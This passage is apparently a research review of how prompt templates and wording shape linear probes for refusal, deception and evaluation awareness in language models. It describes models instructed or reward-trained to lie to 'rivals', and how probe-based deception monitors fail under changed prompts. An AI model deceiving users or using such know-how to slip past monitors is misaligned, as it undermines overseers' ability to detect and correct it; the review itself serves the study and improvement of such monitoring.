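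The question also changed how the conversations compared with each other. Scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores after the question and after the real message was only 0.12. The standard deviation of scores after the question was typically a fifth of its usual size. A threshold set on ordinary turns wouldn't work after the question, and correcting the shift wouldn't restore the original ranking.

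All the questions asked for only a single digit, so the large shift may come from this unusual demand rather than from being asked a question. The result doesn't contradict the success of the key phrase, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained their probe with the phrase in place, while Martorell and Bianchi trained theirs without the question.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The best-studied information in template tokens is whether a chat model will refuse a request. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* fits a logistic regression to predict refusal from the representation at the first assistant token. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models with safety training tend to rely on the template tokens for such decisions.

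Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, computed one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations from harmful requests that the model accepted and from harmless requests that it refused.

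The result depended on which token was read. At the last token of the user's request, the exceptions grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model would accept the request, so an accepted harmful request fell among the accepted harmless ones. In their online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers report that of the nearby tokens they tried, only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harmfulness.

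Two researchers could thus train probes on the same requests and labels, read tokens a few positions apart, and measure different things. Both probes would score well on ordinary requests and differ only on the exceptions, where a monitor is most useful. Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern for truth, in which the end of a statement seemed to store whether it was true and the end of the prompt stored the upcoming answer. Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that judgement and behaviour are separate, because the two conflict in their exceptions.

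The exceptions may not be typical requests. A harmful request that a model accepts may be milder than one it refuses, and a harmless request that it refuses may contain alarming words. But alarming words would probably put the refused harmless requests near the harmful cluster at both positions, so they don't easily explain why the grouping changes.

### The same items with and without the template

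The effect of the chat template itself is harder to determine, because few researchers have tested a probe on the same items with and without it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) makes a related comparison, but it measures models' answers. On 200 maths questions, with one worked example in the prompt in both conditions, adding the chat template lowered accuracy in all six models, usually substantially. The template's markers therefore change what a model computes, even though they contain nothing about the question. A probe would not necessarily do worse as well, since a model can give a wrong answer when its activations still contain the information needed for the right one.

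A direct test with probes would have to separate the effect of the header before the sentence from the effect of the markers after it. A researcher could train a probe at the full stop of bare sentences, then apply it at the full stop of the same sentences inside the template. Any drop in performance would come from the text before the sentence. Applying the same probe at the assistant header would add the effect of reading from a different position. The test would also need probes refitted at both positions.

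Ichmoukhamedov and Martens come close to isolating the effect of chat markers, but their short conversations add wording as well as structure. They show that a truth direction learned from statements can transfer well to a chat when the claim comes last, but not how much the markers alone would change.

### Base and chat models

Chat models learn their markers during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Comparing a base model in plain text with a chat model in its template therefore changes both the training and the prompt format. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B the same prompt, with four worked examples, two true and two false, followed by a new statement. They computed a truth direction in each model as the difference between the mean activations of true and false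 statements.

The truth directions of the base and chat models were very similar, and a direction from one model could influence the other's judgements. Refusal directions differed more, and those from base models had only a limited effect in the chat models. This makes sense because a base model needs information about truth to predict text, while models learn to refuse requests mainly in post-training.

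*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports a similar pattern using saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Harmfulness directions from late in the base model's training had modest effects in the final chat model, while directions from any stage of post-training had much stronger effects.

Du and colleagues also swapped activations between models. Inserting a base model's activations for a true statement into a chat model's run on a false one nearly always moved the answer toward "TRUE", but inserting a chat model's activations into a base model often failed. So a truth probe trained on a base model has a reasonable chance of working on the chat version, at least in plain text. Even if the two models' truth directions are similar, though, a shift in the activations could make the probe's threshold wrong.

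Dong and colleagues tested whether a probe needs chat markers or post-training. They converted their agents' conversations to plain text ending in "ASSISTANT:" and a line break, and trained new probes on the base versions of two models. For Qwen3-8B, probes had an AUROC of 0.964 on the base version and 0.976 on the chat version in its own template. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.945 on the base version and 0.934 on the chat version. An ordinary word and a line break worked about as well in the base models as special tokens did in the chat models. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, so these results don't show that a probe trained on one version would work on the other.

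## How much of a probe's score comes from the prompts used to build it

In most of the experiments so far, both classes of text use the same prompt template. Researchers who study deception or evaluation awareness often use the template to define the classes instead. They put two opposed instructions in front of the same text and train a probe to tell the two versions apart.

A researcher can write dozens of versions of an instruction to be honest or dishonest, build a probe from each, and measure how much the probes differ. The three views predict different results. If wording matters little, all the versions should produce similar probes with similar scores. If wording elicits information, scores should differ, and the meaning of an instruction should predict what its probe detects. If probes detect the wording itself, scores should depend on details that have little to do with the property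 of interest.

### The same statement after two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a deception probe of this kind in 2025 that several later studies use. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then inserts a true statement as the model's response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." In a second prompt, the same statement follows an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the two instructions form an instruction pair. The researcher then trains a logistic regression on the activations at the statement's tokens to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

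The researcher leaves out the last five tokens, where it becomes clear whether the statement is true. Both classes contain the same statements, so a statement's truth alone doesn't identify its class. But a true ending after the dishonest instruction means the response didn't follow the instruction, and a probe could learn to detect this mismatch instead of an intention to deceive.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.963 for a reproduction of the probe in Llama 3.3 70B, tested on role-play scenarios where a character has a reason to lie. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses.

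However, the instruction perfectly predicts the label during training, so the probe may fail when both classes share an instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question correctly as an ordinary assistant and wrongly as the persona. The Goldowsky-Dill probe separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.862. When both answers came after the persona's system prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

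Another of their tests suggests one reason. Each prompt contains a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The test compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest than the correct answer that didn't. Almost all the earlier probes in the comparison also scored below chance, including some built without instruction pairs, so instruction pairs can't be the only cause.

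The persona test suggests that small changes in wording may affect a probe's score. The probe from *Representation Engineering* uses the same statements as the other probe and nearly the same instructions, with "untruthful" instead of "dishonest", but it kept an AUROC of 0.824 when the answers shared a persona prompt. The two probes also compute their directions differently, so the change of word may not explain the gap.

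The direction captures more than the instruction, though. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous deception, where the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous examples.

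### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the instruction pair matters compared with other choices. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, layer, training statements and tokens, and tested each on 150 responses from three deception datasets. They then used an analysis of variance to split the variation in AUROC among these choices.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
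|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.10 across instruction pairs and 0.02 across layers. The variances are 0.0100 and 0.0004, so the instruction pair accounts for 96% of the total. If the researchers had used close paraphrases instead, and the standard deviation across instruction pairs had been only 0.03, the instruction pair would account for 69%. If they had kept the original pairs but included layers where the probe barely works, and the standard deviation across layers had reached 0.10, the instruction pair would account for 50%.

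Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs, on subjects from white lies to invented evidence, but tried only three layers of Gemma, none of them early. Seven of the pairs are controls about jokes, ignorance and other non-deceptive behaviour, and including any of these in the sweep would have widened the spread. Across a whole model, the choice of layer may matter more. When von Klinski and colleagues used held-out training data to choose a layer for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, this method gave layer 4, but they moved the probe to layer 22 to give it an advantage.

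The training statements account for a small share partly because the design puts the same statements in both classes, so most of what a statement adds to the activations cancels out in the comparison. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But a probe that only detected the word "dishonest" in the instruction would depend just as little on the content.

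Even with these reservations, a share of about 70% in two very different models suggests that wording matters substantially. Jayabahu also found that wording had large effects. Probes trained to detect a deceptive instruction in four wordings had AUROCs from 0.404 to 1.000 when tested on a fifth, depending on the layer and which wording was held out.

### Choosing the best instruction pair

For the rest of their study, Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction pairs on ten deception datasets, using one layer of Gemma and one set of statements. The default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on held-out validation examples reached 0.721. When the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797.

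The last figure is an upper limit, because the choice relies on test labels, which a developer monitoring a new system wouldn't have. Some of the gain is also luck. One of the datasets has only 54 responses, half of them honest, and an AUROC of 0.70 on that many responses has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 0.83 on average. Luck matters less for the real probes, because they share their test responses and most of the datasets are larger.

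To check how stable the ranking was, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. The differences between pairs are therefore partly real, but finding the best pair this way requires labelled examples from the target dataset.

If the right wording elicits the right information, a researcher should be able to choose a good prompt pair by its meaning alone. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with generated responses for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and hoaxes. The probe built for each kind ranked among the top three at detecting that kind in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the default probe in 12.

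This result moderately supports the elicitation view. Many probes did well on several kinds of deception, which suggests that the instruction pairs share a general signal. But the test responses also came from prompts that told the model to deceive, so the result may not extend to spontaneous deception. Luikham's probes for separate kinds of deception, trained on instructed examples, correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

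The largest gain from a matched pair came on MASK questions that the model can answer correctly but has a reason to lie about. The probe built from the default pair had an AUROC of 0.374, while one built from a pair about giving convenient answers under pressure reached 0.697. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation. The default probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe built from instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to truth-telling in a role that calls for lying, which fits the finding that it does not distinguish obedience from honesty.

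Probes trained on examples from the ten test datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Some of that performance may come from clues specific to each dataset, but the honest and deceptive responses are still separable in the activations. The instruction pairs produce directions that miss much of the difference.

The best instruction pair may also depend on the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports a search over ten instruction pairs and every layer in two Qwen3 models. The best pair for the 32B model described a role that provides accurate or false information, while the best pair for the 8B model described someone who gives accurate information or spreads misinformation. Even these pairs had AUROCs of only 0.606 and 0.527, respectively, on TruthfulQA. If different wordings suit different models, comparing models with a single wording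 may favour some of them by accident.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Studies of evaluation awareness often compare models by probe score. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness increases with model size across 15 models from four families. Manek (2026) found no such consistent increase across 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

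Both studies subtract the mean activation for deployment prompts from the mean for evaluation prompts, then test how well the resulting direction separates 400 other prompts, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. Each model's score is how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer, so an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3 gives a score of 0.2.

Noël studied how this score varies when only the wording of the evaluation and deployment prompts changes. He paired each of six framings that announce an evaluation with each of six that describe ordinary use, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two framings surround the same task text, so any difference between two pairs' directions comes from the framings.

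Two directions built with the same framing pair on separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built with different framing pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. These figures come from ten models in four families. Using only the last token instead of averaging over all tokens gave similar results.

The agreement within a pair is near-perfect because the task text is the same under both framings, so subtraction largely removes it and leaves the effect of the framings. A single task text recovered a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99. In Manek's data, where the questions vary, the direction from one question had a cosine of 0.14.

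Noël also split the variation among directions into parts. All the framing pairs shared 27.3% of it, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If the directions have equal length, this implies a cosine of about 0.27 between directions from pairs with no framing in common, 0.67 when the pairs share an evaluation framing, and 0.59 when they share a deployment framing. The average over all combinations is 0.375, which matches the measured value.

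A cosine of 0.27 is still well above chance, so the framings have something in common, perhaps the idea of being tested. A low cosine doesn't prove that two probes rank prompts differently, so the scores are better evidence. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models under three framing pairs. Each row uses the same evaluation framing, which describes an oversight team watching the session.

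| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an application's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first pair would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, and one who used the third would conclude that it shrinks. The third correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three models have nearly equal scores. Over all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

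With only four models, chance could easily produce both positive and negative correlations. Noël calculates that if each correlation were equally likely to have either sign, there would be an 83% chance of all six evaluation framings showing both. He therefore split the test prompts in half and estimated each framing pair's trend on both halves. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller test sets. The trend therefore depends largely on the framing pair, not on which test prompts were sampled.

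Two other model families also showed both positive and negative trends, but a larger share were positive. The correlation was positive for 67% of the framing pairs in Qwen3, across six model sizes, and for 83% in OLMo-2, across four.

### Why more test prompts don't help

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to estimate how reliably the scores rank models. Its main quantity, the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variance relevant to the ranking that comes from lasting differences between models:

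E = M / (M + T/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models. T is the template-by-model variance, which measures how much framing pairs change the models' scores relative to each other. I is the same quantity for test prompts, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses k framing pairs and n blocks of test prompts. If a framing pair raises every model's score equally, the increase doesn't affect the ranking or enter the formula.

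In the four Qwen2.5 models, M was only 0.8% of the total variance. Noël reports that T is 13.4 times I, and that E would reach only 0.021 with one framing pair and unlimited test prompts. With M set to 1, 1/(1 + T) = 0.021, so T is about 47 and I is about 47/13.4, or 3.5.

These values agree with Noël's other results. He used four blocks of test prompts, so with unlimited framing pairs the formula gives 1/(1 + 3.5/4) = 0.53. He reports 0.541, and the difference is due to rounding. With an R of about 32, the formula also gives his coefficient of 0.018 for one framing pair and four blocks. The table uses these rounded values to project the coefficients for larger studies.

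| Framing pairs | Blocks of test prompts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 40 | 0.80 |

Using a hundred times as many test prompts hardly changes the coefficient, because all of them use the same direction. If a framing pair happens to suit the 7B model but not the 3B model, more test prompts only measure that advantage more precisely. Other framing pairs favour other models, so averaging over many pairs cancels these advantages. But once there are many framing pairs, the test prompts become the main source of error, so reaching the usual standard of 0.80 requires more framing pairs and more test prompts.

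Noël's estimate that about nine framing pairs could be enough differs from the table because it assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores do. Manek's scores for these four models span 0.102, while their averages over Noël's 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. For nine pairs and four blocks to reach 0.80, M would have to be about 28 in the units used here, instead of 1. The assumption is generous, because Manek's scores come from a single set of contrast prompts, and their spread may be due to that choice. In OLMo-2, however, the measured differences between models were larger, and ten pairs would be enough.

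The formula treats the 36 framing pairs as independent, although they combine only six evaluation framings with six deployment framings. When Noël accounts for this, the coefficient for all 36 pairs is only 0.257, and he estimates that a reliable ranking would require 56 evaluation framings.

### Directions without any content

The two classes in the 400 test prompts also differ in format and source. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A text-only baseline that counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" pointed to testing prompts, and words like "write" and "me" to deployment prompts. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Noël points out that comparing the baseline with the probes isn't fair, because only the baseline was trained on labels from this test set. But the baseline's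 high score means that any direction related to layout or source could score well, as Devbunova found with the rewritten user requests.

Noël therefore compared Manek's scores with those of directions that contain no consistent information about evaluation. Manek's direction comes from about 200 questions with two possible answers each, one signalling evaluation and the other deployment. For each question, Noël took the difference between the two answers' activations and flipped its sign at random, then averaged the results. The questions, layers and scoring stayed the same.

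Even useless directions get positive scores here, because the score comes from the best of 24 or more layers and counts a reversed ranking as a success. They should score 0 at a single layer when the classes don't otherwise differ, but these two classes differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction picks up some of the difference. At a single layer, random directions were on average about 0.10 away from an AUROC of 0.5.

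Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's scores. For the 7B model, Manek's score was 0.190, while the content-free average was 0.220 with one chat format and 0.203 with another. Noël tested both formats because the released code contains both, with no record of which produced the published scores. Manek's score exceeded the content-free average by two standard deviations for one model with the first format and for two other models with the second.

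These comparisons show that the test can't reliably distinguish Manek's directions from arbitrary ones, not that the models lack evaluation awareness. The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël also ran the comparison for refusal, and across both subjects only 3 of 11 results were clearly better than a content-free direction. The refusal results are harder to interpret because the probe's AUROC was close to 1 and had little room to exceed the comparison.

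### The published scaling claims

Chaudhary and colleagues' result holds up better. Larger models often have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score high by chance. Noël estimated this advantage for each of the 15 models and subtracted it, which lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

This correction doesn't address the choice of prompts. Noël didn't run the content-free comparison on these models, which would require running all 15, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Word counts also separate the 400 test prompts almost perfectly. Chaudhary and colleagues found that formatting had a large effect when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates. The default template gave a much higher peak AUROC than the other two, which they attribute to the developers optimizing that template for the model. The explanation is plausible, but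 it means that this model's place on the curve depends on its chat template.

They also left Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because those models didn't become more aware with size, and cited reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark data. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones under exactly half of the framing pairs. Contamination should affect a model's scores under any framing, so testing several framings would help show whether contamination or the choice of framing explains the Qwen results.

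Manek's main claim was that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness came earlier in larger Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models than in smaller ones. Noël found that the AUROC is nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the test prompts can move the best layer a long way. When he resampled the prompts, it typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The shift with model size may be real, but the best layer can't be located precisely enough to establish it.

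Noël also attributes the two studies' disagreement about the effect of size to the wording of their prompts, but this claim is less convincing. Both studies describe a set of 203 contrast prompts and follow the same earlier method, so they appear to have used the same wording. They tested different generations of models, which could explain the disagreement. Noël notes that both published correlations lie within the range he found, but that range, from −0.99 to +0.94, would include almost any correlation. His experiment shows that wording can reverse the trend, but it doesn't establish that wording caused the disagreement between these studies.

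The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main coefficients come from only four models, which is very few for estimating how much models differ. When Noël recalculated the single-pair coefficient to compare model families, it was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. He also designed the framings to differ, with scenarios ranging from a leaderboard to a safety exercise, so they aren't a random sample of what researchers write. As with Natarajan and colleagues' instruction pairs, a narrower set would probably have given wording a smaller share of the variance. In all three families, though, the template-by-model variance was larger than the variance between models.

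The problem is most serious for rankings and trends. Heidari and colleagues can conclude that all six of their models separate MASK prompts from WildChat prompts without ranking the models. To decide which model is most aware of being tested, they would need scores from many sets of prompt pairs, not just one.

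## Whether context changes the representation or only the fitted probe

Noël and Natarajan's team varied the prompts used to build a probe and kept the test prompts the same. Context can also change on the test side, as when a developer puts a system prompt, a few worked examples or an earlier conversation before the same items. If the probe's score then changes, either the model now represents those items differently or the researcher has fitted a new probe with a different direction.

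A frozen probe rules out the second explanation, because its direction never changes.

### Two labels that agree during training

Jayabahu studied the problem in a game where a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The system prompt states a secret value, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. In the main version, the user also gives a two-letter code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

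| Flag set to 1 | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to write | K | L |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. In these trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same number, so training a probe for truth produces the same probe as training one for the prescribed answer. High accuracy on new ally trials can't show which of the two the probe detects.

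On rival trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites. Swapping them changes an AUROC of x to 1 − x, as flipping the sign of the scores would, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed this relationship for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but it follows from the labels alone, so the check is a test of the code and not evidence about the models.

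The 0.006 comes from a version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu trained with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. It is the average over three training runs for an ally-trained probe at the final layer. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true value as its label, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The ally-trained probe also ranked the rival trials correctly in earlier layers, and began to fail only from about layer 24 of 42.

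The activations must contain more than the answer and the user's role, because the mixed probe can't compute the true value from those two alone. The true value equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role can express that rule.

The probe might just be reading a copy of the value, since the prompt states it and the mixed probe was already perfect at layer 4. Jayabahu therefore built a harder version in which the model has to work out the value from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, both given in the prompt. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it wasn't copying a single token. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the case of a model that always deceives.

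The mixed probe was also trained on about 700 trials, and the ally-trained probe on about 350. More ally trials would have had the same ambiguity, so the extra data probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, but Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size. A developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying might not have any rival trials to train on.

A probe can also follow the truth despite this ambiguity. A version of Llama-3.1-8B and one of Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the flag. Probes trained on ally trials from these models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. The labels fit both the truth and the answer, so which one a probe follows depends on the activations.

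Labels can also overlap only in part. Suppose a researcher gives a model honest and deceptive instructions equally often and lets it write its own answers to rivals (the usual instruction-pair probes insert a ready-made response instead). The label "told to lie" then agrees with the label "lied" on this share of the trials:

½ · [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Here d₁ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d₂ is how often it lies under the deceptive one. For Llama-3.1-8B these rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. The trials where the labels disagreed can show which one a probe follows. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so it had no such trials.

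### Fourteen system prompts

Jayabahu's second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B without reward training and varied the part of the system prompt about rivals. The 15 wordings ranged from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value is wise to a demand to lie on every rival request. Jayabahu trained a probe on the ally trials of one reference wording, froze it, and tested it on the rival trials of the other 14. Jayabahu also refitted the probe for each wording on that wording's own ally trials.

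The variation across prompts seems to come mostly from refitting the probe, rather than from prompts reversing the model's representation of truth. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Under the strictest wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both had classified that wording's held-out ally trials perfectly.

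A toy example shows how this can happen when the representation has hardly changed. Suppose one coordinate of the activations stands for the true value and another for the prescribed answer, each averaging +1 or −1. On ally trials the two agree, and the best probe gives more weight to the less noisy one. Under the reference prompt, the variance is 0.1 for the true value and 0.3 for the answer, so the best probe gives the true value three times as much weight as the answer. Under a second prompt the variances are swapped, and so are the best weights. The table shows how both probes perform under the second prompt.

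| Probe | Weights (truth, answer) | AUROC on ally trials | AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the reference prompt | 3, 1 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| Refitted on the second prompt | 1, 3 | 1.000 | 0.005 |

The class averages stayed the same, and only the noise changed. Jayabahu didn't establish whether noise or something else moved the refitted probes in Llama.

Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread. In the 12 pairs of wordings with nearly the same rate of lying, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 in the 10 pairs that had them.

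The wording changed the activations. Jayabahu ran the same 400 games under every wording and measured how far each activation moved from its counterpart under the reference prompt. In the final layer, activations moved by an average of 24% of the reference activation's length on ally trials and 36% on rival trials. From layer 16 on, rival trials moved further than ally trials under all 14 wordings. So the prompt changed what the model computed about rivals, but the frozen probe's ranking mostly stayed the same.

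That stability may be partly due to the choice of reference. A probe frozen from the strictest wording would have ranked that wording's own rival trials almost in reverse, and it might have done the same on the other wordings. Jayabahu didn't test this. Frozen probes can also miss information that is clearly present. In the reward-trained Gemma, mixed probes frozen from the game with a stated flag fell to 0.282 on the queue game, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

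### System prompts that tell a model to lie

The same ambiguity affects earlier work on instructed lying. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, under system prompts that told it to be honest or to lie. Its accuracy could exceed 95% under the honest prompts and fall below 5% under the best lying prompts. They trained linear probes to predict whether a statement was true from the output of a single attention head at the last token. They tested each probe under the prompt it was trained on (a refitted probe) and under the opposite prompt (a frozen probe).

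In the early and middle layers, a fair number of frozen probes transferred with up to about 90% accuracy, and the directions from the two prompts were very similar. After about layer 23, many frozen probes became less accurate, some falling to 10%, and the directions from the two prompts were opposite. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates this estimate around layers 19 to 23.

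The late reversal could also occur if the probes in late layers detect the expected answer instead of the truth. The expected answer matches the truth under the honest prompt and is its opposite under the lying prompt, so probes trained on truth labels would point in opposite directions under the two prompts, even if the model also kept an unchanged record of the truth. The early transfer is more informative, since a probe that detected the answer would have ranked the lying trials in reverse.

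Campbell and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When they copied the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run, the share of correct answers rose from 2% to 63%. Copying just 46 selected heads in those layers raised it to 83% on a set of scientific facts. This test uses no probe, so the system prompt must have changed the model's computation. But it may have changed only how the model prepares its answer, and not how it represents what is true.

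*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The deceptive prompt cut Llama's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. The researchers refitted their probes for each prompt and trained them to predict whether the model would write "True" or "False". These probes did well under all three prompts. This shows only that the upcoming answer is readable, which doesn't establish the researchers' inference that the factual signal survives deception. When a model obeys an instruction to lie, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other.

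Long and colleagues also compared the prompts without fitting a probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, and averaged these features over all the statements in a dataset. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer, while those for the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The amount of altered text can't explain this difference, because the truthful prompt shares more of its wording with the deceptive prompt than with the neutral one.

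However, each average combines true and false statements. A uniform shift of all the activations would move the averages just as far without changing how a frozen truth probe ranks the statements. The result is good evidence of a shift but doesn't show that the difference between true and false statements has flipped.

### Worked examples

Few-shot contexts can also lead a model to wrong answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong. They used the logit lens to track each model's answer through the layers. The logit lens uses the model's own output layer, so it needs no training and, like a frozen probe, stays the same for every prompt.

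Accuracy was about the same in the early layers whether the examples were correct or incorrect, then diverged at a similar depth on nearly every dataset. In GPT-J, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but 2 of 14 datasets. With incorrect labels, the full model was 37% accurate, and switching off everything after layer 16 raised its accuracy to 48%. Some attention heads in the late layers attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9%.

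Fixed read-outs and head deletion don't involve fitting a probe, so the examples do change the model's computation. But the logit lens reads the answer the model is heading for, and the experiment doesn't measure whether a separate record of the right class survives. The absurd prefix in Burns and colleagues' experiment had little effect on most models' answers, perhaps because its questions were unrelated to the task and gave the model no labels to copy.

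It is also debatable whether copying is an error here. The wrong labels were consistent, with every text of one class getting the same wrong name. A person who saw 40 reviews labelled that way might well conclude that "positive" meant negative in this exercise. Random labels have no such pattern, and they also lowered GPT-J's accuracy, though by about half as much.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used both frozen and refitted probes. They gave three Qwen3 base models a list of fruit names produced by a random walk over a hidden grid with a different fruit at each position. Each model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of another. Each worked example had its own walk over the same grid, with the fruits in different places. Accuracy rose as the number of examples grew from 0 to 32.

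The probe projects the hidden state of each fruit onto a plane (or four dimensions for one kind of grid) and uses the distances to predict which fruits are neighbours. Refitted probes did equally well with any number of examples, so the model encoded the grid even when it couldn't answer the question. Frozen probes did worse the further the number of examples was from the number they were trained on, and those trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without any. In this case, context changes the direction that encodes the information but doesn't remove the information, as when two clouds of points are rotated.

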